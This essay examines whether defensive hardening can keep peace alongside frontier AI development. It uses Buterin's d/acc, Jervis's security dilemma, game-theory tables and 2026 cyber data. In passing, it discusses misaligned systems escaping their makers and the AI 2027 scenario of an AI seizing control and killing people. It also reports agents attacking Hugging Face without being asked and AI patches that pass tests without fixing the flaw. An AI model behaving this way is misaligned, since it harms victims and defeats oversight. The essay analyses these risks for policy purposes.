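# Frontier AI Development Inside Defended Territories: The Risk That Hardening Leaves Open

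## What hardening protects against and what it leaves open

Frontier AI development is the training of AI systems more capable than any that already exist. A small number of companies do most of it, in large data centres in a few countries. One group of proposals for living with such systems focuses on defence: cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against engineered diseases, more secure software, supply networks that keep working when one part fails, and tools that help people recognise fraud. Supporters hope for a stable world of many independent states, where none can conquer another and no single power polices the rest. These measures all protect against attacks, but they don't stop a country from training a dangerous AI system at home. The better defended that country is, the less its neighbours can do about it.

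The best-known version of the proposal is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technical progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He proposed speeding up the technologies that protect people.

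### Terms

Hardening means making people, software, infrastructure and institutions harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. A school that installs good air filters helps protect its pupils from both ordinary influenza and an engineered virus, without needing to know who might release one.

A defended territory is the area an actor governs and protects well enough that outsiders cannot enter it, or seize or disable what is in it, without greater losses than they are willing to accept. Switzerland, protected by its mountains, is the usual example. Such protection makes invasion harder but not impossible, and a French army overran Switzerland in 1798.

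The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. In cryptocurrency, for example, generating a secret key takes almost no computing power, while guessing it would take more than exists. Thieves therefore look for careless owners and faulty software instead, and they find plenty of both. Even so, as Buterin pointed out, most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency had gone unstolen for over a decade.

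A defence-dominant equilibrium is a lasting state in which defence is so much cheaper than attack that no actor gains by attacking. Suppose an attack costs the attacker C, has probability p of success, and would be worth V if it succeeded. An actor gains by attacking when pV exceeds C. Hardening lowers p and raises C, and the equilibrium holds while pV stays below C for every actor and every target. A world of island states would be in this equilibrium if sinking an invasion fleet cost a tenth as much as building one. But p and C both depend on the attacker's tools, so a new weapon can end the equilibrium even if all existing defences remain intact.

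A decisive actor is a state, company or AI system strong enough to impose its will on all others. None exists today, but one candidate is the "multinational AGI consortium", a proposed international body for building the most advanced AI. Buterin thought that if such a body succeeded, it would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government.

Finally, a misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and overseers did not intend. Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave a mild example in early 2023, when it produced lines such as "You are an enemy of mine and of Bing", as Buterin recalled in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. It is doubtful that the chatbot had aims in any serious sense, and the worry is about later systems that plainly do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argued that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially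 surpasses humans in every capacity, would very likely pursue goals and very likely have the wrong ones.

### Why anyone wants a world without a decisive actor

Where attack is easy, people who cannot protect themselves need a protector, and the protector tends to stay. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expected a world that favours offence to go through a war of all against all and then settle into rule by the strongest. Small, free communities can survive without a protector if defence is easy. The evidence for this is mostly geographical. Switzerland has devolved power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, which Buterin attributed partly to its mountains. The hill peoples of Zomia, in upland South-East Asia, kept their independence in similar terrain, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. These cases are suggestive but hand-picked. Afghanistan's mountains have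 worn down several invaders, yet the country has not developed a political system like Switzerland's.

AI makes the fear of a single ruler more pressing. Rulers in a distant capital could never watch everyone, and they had to rely on local officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Automated surveillance and robotic armies would weaken both limits. In the 2023 essay, Buterin worried that the methods that let a company of 500 people serve a hundred million customers might also let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep a whole country under control.

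Governments have the same fear of one another. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggested picturing a major government chosen at random, instead of your own, as master of the world. Few people would accept that. Buterin also ran nine small online polls, which asked whether respondents would rather give one body a decade's head start on highly advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everybody. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin's respondents are presumably warier of central power than most people, so the margins mean little, but delay won whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body.

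In the same interview, Buterin also laid out the respectable case for having a single developer. It would have nobody to race against, and a system that began to look dangerous could be shut down in one place. But everyone's safety would then depend on whoever controlled the shutdown, which Buterin considers the flaw because the risk often comes from the centre.

### Armour for the sheep

Buterin sorts defences into four kinds, two of which, physical and biological, protect things made of atoms. Physical defence includes missile shields, but Buterin considers infrastructure that keeps working under stress more important, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Satellite internet, for example, kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Biological defence covers air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection and rapid vaccines,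 with the goal of producing a vaccine locally within a month of an outbreak's start.

The other two protect information. Cyber defence deals with attacks such as hacking, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. One example is a phone's separate security chip, which stays safe even if the rest of the phone is compromised. What Buterin calls info defence deals with cases such as misleading posts, where reasonable people often can't agree on who the attacker is. A favourite example is Community Notes, a system on Twitter that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

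In a July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI soon arrives and in one branch kills everyone, Buterin argued for defence that does more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means finding dangerous actors and stopping them before they act. Doing this thoroughly requires surveillance of everybody and a hegemon to run it. Without a hegemon, each state's hunting looks to the others like preparation for war. A powerful AI might also capture the whole apparatus and use it to attack. Armour, such as an air filter, has none of these drawbacks because it threatens nobody.

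In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reprinted the essay with comments and identified this passage as perhaps the only one of its policy conclusions he rejected. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, also prefers armour where it is possible, but often it isn't. Societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because nobody can go through life in body armour. KokotajloAppl​ies the same reasoning to superintelligence and argues that what matters is whether the most powerful AI systems are safe, however well everyone else has prepared. Buterin had conceded part of this in 2023, when he remarked that nobody wants a world of literal body armour.

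The disagreement matters in practice because a defender can harden its own systems without any authority over the attacker, whereas hunting the attacker means going to where the attacker is based.

### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory abroad releases an engineered virus. Biological defence slows its spread with filters and ultraviolet lamps that reduce the virus in the air, tests that identify infected people so they can stay home, and later vaccines. Info defence helps people believe a true warning, and resilient supply chains keep them fed while they wait. The defending country does not need to enter the laboratory or even learn which one it was, which matters because artificial plagues are hard to trace. But a sufficiently contagious virus can still spread. If the measures together cut transmission tenfold, a virus that each patient would otherwise pass to eight others passes to 0.8 on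 average and the outbreak dies away, while one that would otherwise pass to fifteen still passes to 1.5 and keeps spreading.

Cyber defence and physical security are the right tools for stopping foreign agents from stealing a company's model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Every improvement in these tools makes the theft harder, but they cannot undo it. The thief then has a perfect copy, and if the thief's own territory is well defended, nobody can go in and delete it. Everyone else is left with their own defences against whatever the thief does with the model. Hardening does slow developers who are behind the leader, because training a system takes longer than stealing one, but it does not slow the leader.

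The last case is a state that trains a new system in its own data centre, with its own engineers, on chips it already owns. Nothing leaves the country and nobody attacks anyone, so none of Buterin's four kinds of defence hinders the training run. Air filters abroad have no virus to catch, and patching software protects neighbours from later hacking but does not slow the training. The state's own hardening also protects the run from missiles, saboteurs and spies.

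A defence can regulate what crosses a border but not what people make behind it. The chips for a training run may come from abroad, and a supplier who refuses to sell them can affect the run before it begins. But such an export control limits what others can develop and doesn't repel attacks, so it belongs with the restrictions on development that hardening was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also less effective against a state that makes its own chips or has stockpiled them.

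### The argument in six steps

1. Hardening blocks attacks from outside up to some level of attacker capability. The tenfold cut in transmission is a simple example of such a level. Some defences have a much higher one: if engineers prove mathematically that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, no amount of cleverness will find that flaw. The attacker then has to look for something the proof does not cover, such as the hardware or the staff.

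2. Hardening puts no limit on development at home. This follows almost from the definition, and the main exception is the one above, an actor whose plan was to copy someone else's system.

3. Some actor will keep developing. This is a prediction about people, and it could be wrong. Buterin gives a reason to believe it: outside a totalitarian world, standing still is unstable, because whoever cheats most gets ahead. Buterin also grants that restraint can work for a while, and cites the success so far of nuclear non-proliferation. The developers need not be reckless, either. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, took issue with the writer Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open a plan under which the more careful companies build very dangerous AI first and spend their head start making it safe. To Buterin this amounts in practice to the same thing as open jingoism about winning the race.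 Both plans say that the good side must go faster.

4. The result could exceed what the builders of the defences planned for, or escape its makers. These are separate dangers. If the new system obeys its owners, the owners may become attackers of a kind nobody prepared for, and the sum that kept the peace, pV below C, comes out differently. If the system is misaligned, it starts out inside the walls, and its makers are the first people at risk. Buterin's 2023 essay took the possibility seriously: an AI that improves itself may pull ahead of its rivals very quickly, and once AI systems are more powerful than humans, no outside force remains to restore the balance. "Could" is a weak word, of course. How much restraint the danger justifies depends on how likely it is.

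5. So stability needs development restraint, that is, some binding limit on what AI systems an actor may train, on what hardware, or how fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reached a similar place from another direction. Looking for an alternative to letting AI systems take charge of the world, Mowshowitz found that every proposal was either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. The obvious way out of this step is for defenders to improve as fast as attackers do. If they reliably can, restraint is a useful extra and stability does not hang on it.

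6. Someone must be able to enforce that restraint inside territories that outsiders cannot enter. A state can invite inspectors in, and then the restraint lasts as long as the invitation. If outsiders can force their way in, the territory was not a defended one to begin with. The better the hardening works, the more the restraint depends on consent.

Buterin accepts much of this argument, so it counts against hardening alone, not against d/acc as he now presents it. In his 2023 essay, he admitted that the defences he listed did not yet address superintelligent AI. Critics worried about AI safety replied that if such systems were only a few years off, speeding up good technologies would not be enough and somebody would have to slow down the bad ones. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to the essay and responded in 2025 by proposing legal liability for harm done with AI and,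 if that proved too weak, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he repeated that slowing superintelligent AI is good and favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware. By late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his programme combined distributed defences and public access to models with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

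Buterin and the six steps differ on how long the restraint has to last. Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, because whatever a supercomputer can do today a laptop will probably be able to do in five years. On this view, a pause gives people time to build defences, which then provide enough protection without it. If step 4 is right, defences may never be enough on their own, and the limits on development would have to stay. Buterin also writes in the 2025 essay that a military is the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and that a government regulating AI will by default exempt its own military from the limits.

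## Why an actor safe from attack would go on training stronger systems

According to step 3 of the argument, some actor will keep developing stronger AI even if nobody can conquer anybody else. The best objection comes from the study of war. States arm largely out of fear, so states that feel safe should have less reason to build new weapons, and perhaps less reason to train stronger AI.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even when none of them wants a war. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Germany built a powerful fleet, and Britain believed the fleet was meant for use against Britain.

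Two conditions weaken the dilemma. The first is that defence costs less than the attack it offsets, so a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one. If each reply is half the size of the increase before it, an extra $100 million leads to another $50 million, then $25 million, and the added spending eventually totals about $200 million. The second is that states can see the difference between defensive and offensive weapons. A line of forts, for example, cannot be used to invade a neighbour. Russia chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply any army crossing the border, including Russia's own.

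Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defence from attack** | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and gain by striking first. Arms races and conquests are common. Europe before 1914 came close. | States still alarm one another, but mildly enough that careful ones can all be secure. Most periods of history look like this. |
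| **Outsiders can tell defence from attack** | States can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may pay. An aggressor's build-up gives warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them. |

Trenches and machine guns already favoured the defence before 1914, and Jervis thought Europe would have been in the safest of the four worlds if its governments had understood this. Instead, they expected short, decisive wars and acted on that expectation.

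Hardening, if it worked as its supporters hope, would also lead to that safest world. It would let governments be patient, too, because a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that the American margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. The programme's advocates replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how much damage one breakthrough could do.

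Jervis also saw that protection can shield a state that means harm. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications kept the French army out. Jervis thought cooperation was safest where a partner's cheating does a state little harm but the collapse of the whole agreement does it a lot. Hardening reduces both kinds of harm, so a well-armoured state can trust an agreement on AI at less risk, but it also has less to lose if the agreement fails.

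### Where AI differs from forts and warships

An actor safe from attack still has a defensive reason to train stronger AI systems. It needs to find the flaws in its software defences before an attacker with a newer model does, and that probably takes a model about as good as the attacker's. Jervis described the same problem with submarines. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles suit a purely retaliatory strategy, while the ability to hunt them threatens the other side. Yet a state has to study submarine hunting to know whether its own submarines are safe. This reason for training stronger systems has limits, since air filters and mathematically verified software keep working without a frontier model, and a defender may only need to match its rivals. But a defender that cannot see what its rivals have will be tempted to stay well ahead of them.

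The same system can also do both attack and defence. Avi Parrack (2026) proposed in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could use its larger stock of chips to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. These defenders and attackers are AI workers with different assignments. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that in June 2026 the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity restrictions. A foreign government looking at a data centre from outside cannot see such restrictions. Jervis noted that a new railway alarms the neighbours more if it has no commercial value, because then only an army could want it. A data centre does have commercial value, so the neighbours can infer little from it. At best,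 then, AI belongs in the world where defence has the advantage but outsiders cannot tell it from attack, and where restraint is possible but requires trust.

Other reasons to train stronger systems have nothing to do with fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A country safe from invasion would still want to cure its sick and become richer. Jervis could largely ignore such motives because weapons like battleships offer no comparable medical benefits.

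The last difference is that rivals fear a breakthrough, which may get past present defences. By 1915 everyone could see that the trenches had produced a deadlock. Governments still did not negotiate, and Jervis thought this was partly because they hoped a breakthrough would give the advantage back to the attacker. After the war, Britain and France were satisfied with the peace and expected the defence to go on dominating, so they relaxed. Germany was unhappy with the peace, so it put money and attention into finding a way out of the stalemate, and arrived at Blitzkrieg.

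Jervis himself came to doubt how much fear explains. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalled that Jervis argued, decades later, that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War. If Jervis was right, making both superpowers feel safe would not have been enough to end their rivalry.

### Two safe neighbours and a possible breakthrough

A simple game shows how these motives interact. Two states are safe from each other today, and each must choose whether to restrain its frontier development or continue. Continuing brings a benefit b in medicine, science and income. It also risks an accident, such as a misaligned system escaping, with an expected loss of a to each state. A state that continues alone has a probability q of a breakthrough that defeats its neighbour's defences. The breakthrough would gain that state G and lose its neighbour L. If both continue, we assume they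 stay level and neither can defeat the other. This assumption favours racing, because in practice one state could still lose a close race.

The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row. The neighbour faces the same choice.

| | Neighbour restrains | Neighbour continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −a − qL |
| **Continue** | b + qG − a | b − 2a |

If the neighbour shows restraint, restraint is the better reply when a > b + qG. If the neighbour continues training, continuing is the better reply when a < b + qL. L is probably larger than G, because an actor would lose more from losing its independence than it would gain from dominating a neighbour.

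Take b = 4, G = 20, L = 40 and q = 10 per cent, so that the two thresholds are 6 and 8. The outcome then depends on the cost of an accident:

- **Above 8:** each state restrains whatever the other does.
- **Between 6 and 8:** each restrains if it expects the other to, and continues if it doesn't. At a = 7, continuing alone yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But restraining alone yields −11, against −10 for joining the race. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit.
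- **Between 2 and 6:** each continues whatever the other does, and both regret it. At a = 5, a state that breaks away from mutual restraint gains 1, but when both do so they end up at −6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Below 2:** both continue, and both are better off than if they had stopped.

If hardening becomes so good that no breakthrough can defeat it, q is zero and both thresholds drop to 4. For accident costs between 4 and 8, restraint is then the better reply whatever the neighbour does, which supports Jervis, because safety removes both the fear and the temptation. Below 4, the states continue as before. Between 2 and 4, they are safe from conquest but still make each other worse off, because each gets all the benefits of its own programme and ignores the accident risk it imposes on the other. Defences would solve this if they also stopped a neighbour's accidents at the border,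 but they don't stop the accidents that matter most.

If q rises to 50 per cent instead, mutual restraint is unstable unless an accident would cost more than 14.

Jervis pointed out that states cooperate more easily when they split a large bargain into a series of small ones, since each act of cheating then gains little and the other side can respond. Inspection helps for a similar reason, but neither measure helps much if a single hidden success is decisive.

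The numbers are invented, and real governments act on their own guesses. Step 3 also requires only one actor to keep training stronger systems. Among many states, the one most likely to do so is the one that expects the most benefit or takes the risk of an accident least seriously.

### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's directive on AI oversight, and a plan to speed up innovation followed six months later. According to Garekar, in June 2026 he let companies choose whether to have the government review their new models. The same month David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that the US led China by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through too much regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

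AI companies kept releasing new models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, took the release as a sign that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The same month, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls to extend the American lead. By mid-September Anthropic had followed Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1.

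Then some of the people in the race asked to slow it down. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (statement reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace, saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent safety evaluators but also wanted companies to speed up and spread AI's benefits.

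In the game's terms, Amodei had raised his estimate of *a* and was proposing a Stag Hunt. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but slowing down required cooperation from the other companies and eventually from other governments. Pacing did not mean halting training, and he promised that the United States could do it without losing its lead.

Trump rejected the premise, calling the warnings a hoax and saying that robots would not take over the world. His estimate of a is close to zero, which makes continuing the better choice for him whatever China does. He still gave China as his reason, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

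Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were so worried. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave similar advice, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese news report. That advice works if each company mainly fears its own models. A company that also fears its competitors' models would lose customers by stopping alone and still face the danger from those models. Sacks's stronger point was that the companies could face huge liability claims after a damaging cyberattack, which gives them a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down.

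China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, and White reported that the country had no plans to slow. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei's promise about the American lead makes their view easy to understand. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Jervis's question about the British navy applies here too, because Beijing may see preparation for attack in a lead that Washington considers protective.

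Most of these statements express fear of a rival, so better defences might remove much of the pressure to race. But politicians who dislike regulation would find the Chinese threat a convenient argument even if they were not afraid. Developers who do fear a rival also don't have to go at full speed. Parrack pointed out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time.

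None of this is direct evidence about a well-defended world, because no government in 2026 could count on its defences holding against much stronger AI. The United States is the closest case. Jervis considered it unusually secure from invasion for most of its history, and it has a nuclear deterrent, yet its government argued hard against slowing down AI development. But geography and nuclear weapons do not protect a country from a rival's AI breakthrough. A government that trusted its defences against such a breakthrough might relax, as Britain did in the 1920s. AI companies would have less reason to relax, because they would still be competing for customers.

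## Ways a system built at home could defeat the defences of others

Even the most capable AI system in the world can leave every neighbour as safe as before. It endangers them when it overturns the balance. An actor overturns the balance if it can now profitably attack a target that it could not before. In the earlier notation, the chance of success times the value of success (pV) was below the cost of attacking (C) and is now above it. An actor also overturns the balance if it can get its way without attacking, because others now accept terms they would once have refused. They might accept because refusing would now harm them too much, or because they no longer want to refuse.

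Suppose conquering a neighbour would be worth 1,000, the attacker loses 50 in any attempt, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The expected gain is 10, which is less than the loss, so nobody attacks. A system that raises the chance of success to 10 per cent brings the expected gain to 100, which makes an attack worthwhile. A system that leaves the chance at 1 per cent but cuts the loss below 10 has the same effect. The definition assumes that the attacker weighs gains against losses, but a misaligned system might not be deterred by losses that would deter a government.

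There are at least five routes to such a change: disease, hacking, persuasion, the loss of a nuclear deterrent, and very fast economic growth. The most useful argument about the first three began with *AI 2027*, a scenario in whose darker ending an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Kokotajlo saw no contradiction, because by then the leading companies and their AI systems have bought, absorbed or crushed their competitors, so the same few systems make nearly all the new technology. He and Buterin mostly agree about what defensive technology could do but disagree about who would have it.

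### Disease

Buterin's case on biology depends on multiplying the effects of several defences. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Sensors that immediately tell people they are infected, so that they stay at home, might cut it threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Together these would give an 18-fold cut (4 × 3 × 1.5), and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20.

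Measles is a hard test because it is among the most contagious diseases. In a population without immunity, each patient infects about 12 to 18 others by the usual estimates. Cutting transmission 18-fold lowers that to between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak shrinks or at worst holds steady. With a tenfold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, each patient still infects 1.2 to 1.8 others and measles keeps spreading. His conclusion that even measles could no longer spread therefore holds only in the upper part of the range.

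The 18-fold cut in transmission also depends on nearly everyone having the protection. Suppose each of the three measures reaches only a random half of the population. The air measures then remove 37.5 per cent of transmission instead of 75, home isolation removes a third instead of two thirds, and the immune boost removes a sixth instead of a third. Transmission falls to 0.625 × 0.667 × 0.833, or about 35 per cent, of its original level. That is less than a threefold cut, and a measles patient who would have infected 15 people infects about five. The measures may also overlap, since office filters do nothing extra when the sick colleague is already at home.

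Buterin admits that people today are too slow to install all this, but he points out that the scenario is set in the future. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. He adds that continuously sequencing viruses in the environment, including unknown ones, would make it hard for any disease to spread undetected across the world.

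Other writers are more pessimistic about biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, counts it among the fields where attackers have the advantage and notes that many viruses still have no cure. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable protein-predicting model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to create. This is a serious problem for a defence that relies on medicines, but it matters less for one that relies on clean air, because a filter works without anyone knowing what it has caught.

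Buterin concedes that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his measures do not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized drones. He wants a high chance that any attack would at least partly fail, which might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose.

Disease is an awkward weapon for a state because it can spread back across the border. Hardening weakens that deterrent a little, because a government whose people all breathe filtered air has less to fear from an epidemic than its neighbours do. Hardening is therefore most reassuring when every country has it.

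### Hacking

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defence strongly, though he says many professionals consider true security a lost cause and think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly and keep a stock of undisclosed ones to deter attackers. Once good bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it on every program before release and fix what it finds. Some flaws will survive, because it is hard to specify exactly what a complicated program should do and because nobody will bother to perfect unimportant software. He argues that neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if the scenario's hundred million superintelligent AI copies could not write secure code for those systems, there would be little reason to fear them.

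He also accepts that if only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, it would find plenty of flaws in the short term. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, had already explained why both can be true. They asked what happens when attacker and defender increase their investment in the same proportion, and found that the increases don't cancel out. On a thinly held border, extra troops on both sides help the attacker, who can mass them at a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

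Software has gaps too. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and fixes them. If the two searches are independent, the defender has already fixed a share D/N of whatever the attacker finds, which leaves the attacker with A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws. For a program with 100 flaws and two equally good searchers, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
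|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half of the flaws, and after that they help defenders. Real software gains new flaws as programmers add code, so defenders reach the bottom of the table only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

The table assumes equal tools, but a state that trains a system at home need not share it. If the defender can find 50 flaws and the attacker 90, the attacker has 45 left to use, five times as many as when both can find 90. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that defenders do better when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which may well happen if both use similar AI. With complete overlap and equal ability, the attacker has no flaws left to use in any row of the table. But overlap does little to help a defender with a weaker system. If that system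 finds the 50 easiest flaws and the attacker's finds those and the next 40, the attacker still has 40 to use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also count a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, but in 2026 fixing lagged behind finding. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source programs on its public dashboard. It knew of 5,087 reports to the programs' maintainers and 629 fixes.

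The ledger behind the dashboard looks worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, used an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck to count 217 entries with the status "fixed" and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that the 217 are part of the 629, which counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

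Even on Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws. If defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find, the attacker in the model is left with A × (1 − fD/N) flaws. When f is one eighth and both sides can find all 100 flaws, the attacker keeps 87 or 88 of them instead of none. At that rate, better tools help the attacker at every step in the table. They eventually start to favour defenders only if defenders fix more than half of what they find.

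One eighth is probably too low as a long-term estimate. The ledger gained more than 4,600 entries between early September and early November, and maintainers need time to work through them. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also repair their own products quietly, so outsiders can't count those fixes. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search, which has produced 120 reports to 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them, which he credits to careful checking of each finding before anyone sends it. But that checking takes people, and by October Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand.

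AI may eventually do the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to fix six serious, complicated flaws. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The success rate was low, as models often left some routes open or passed the tests without removing the cause. However, the work began in May 2026 and the companies behind both models have since released stronger ones, so repair could soon become less of a bottleneck.

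### What the attacks of 2026 looked like

A flaw can remain unfixed without having been exploited. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in the subject, but this number makes the situation look less dangerous than Anthropic's publicity did. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the large number of duplicates in the ledger does not show that other people were finding the same flaws, although VulnCheck read it that way.

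In 2026, AI tools found a major flaw deep in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Defenders can start fixing such flaws once they are reported, but a government that found them with a secret system and meant to use them would not report them.

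Ordinary attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, and the centre found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The centre did not think AI had made established security practice obsolete, but organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

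A week later the NCSC was more worried, and warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. Two models had solved the hardest practice network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, one in which the testers had not planted a flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the centre's advice as connecting less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. The advice is still to follow good practice, but organisations have much less time to do so.

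All this fits the upper half of the table fairly well. Both sides are getting better at finding flaws, but defenders cannot yet repair them as fast as they are found. An attacker with a secret frontier system would face defences that often fail even against a cheap open model. The transition is therefore dangerous even if Buterin is right about the end state.

The evidence about the end state is thinner. The best of it comes from a complaint by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program that a great many devices use. Anthropic sent him 45 reports. Of the first 34, Poireault wrote, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity, while VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. This result favours Buterin's argument, because some of the strongest bug finders in existence searched a well-maintained program and found little. A stronger model may still find more. In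 a second article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that it will eventually be feasible to find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software.

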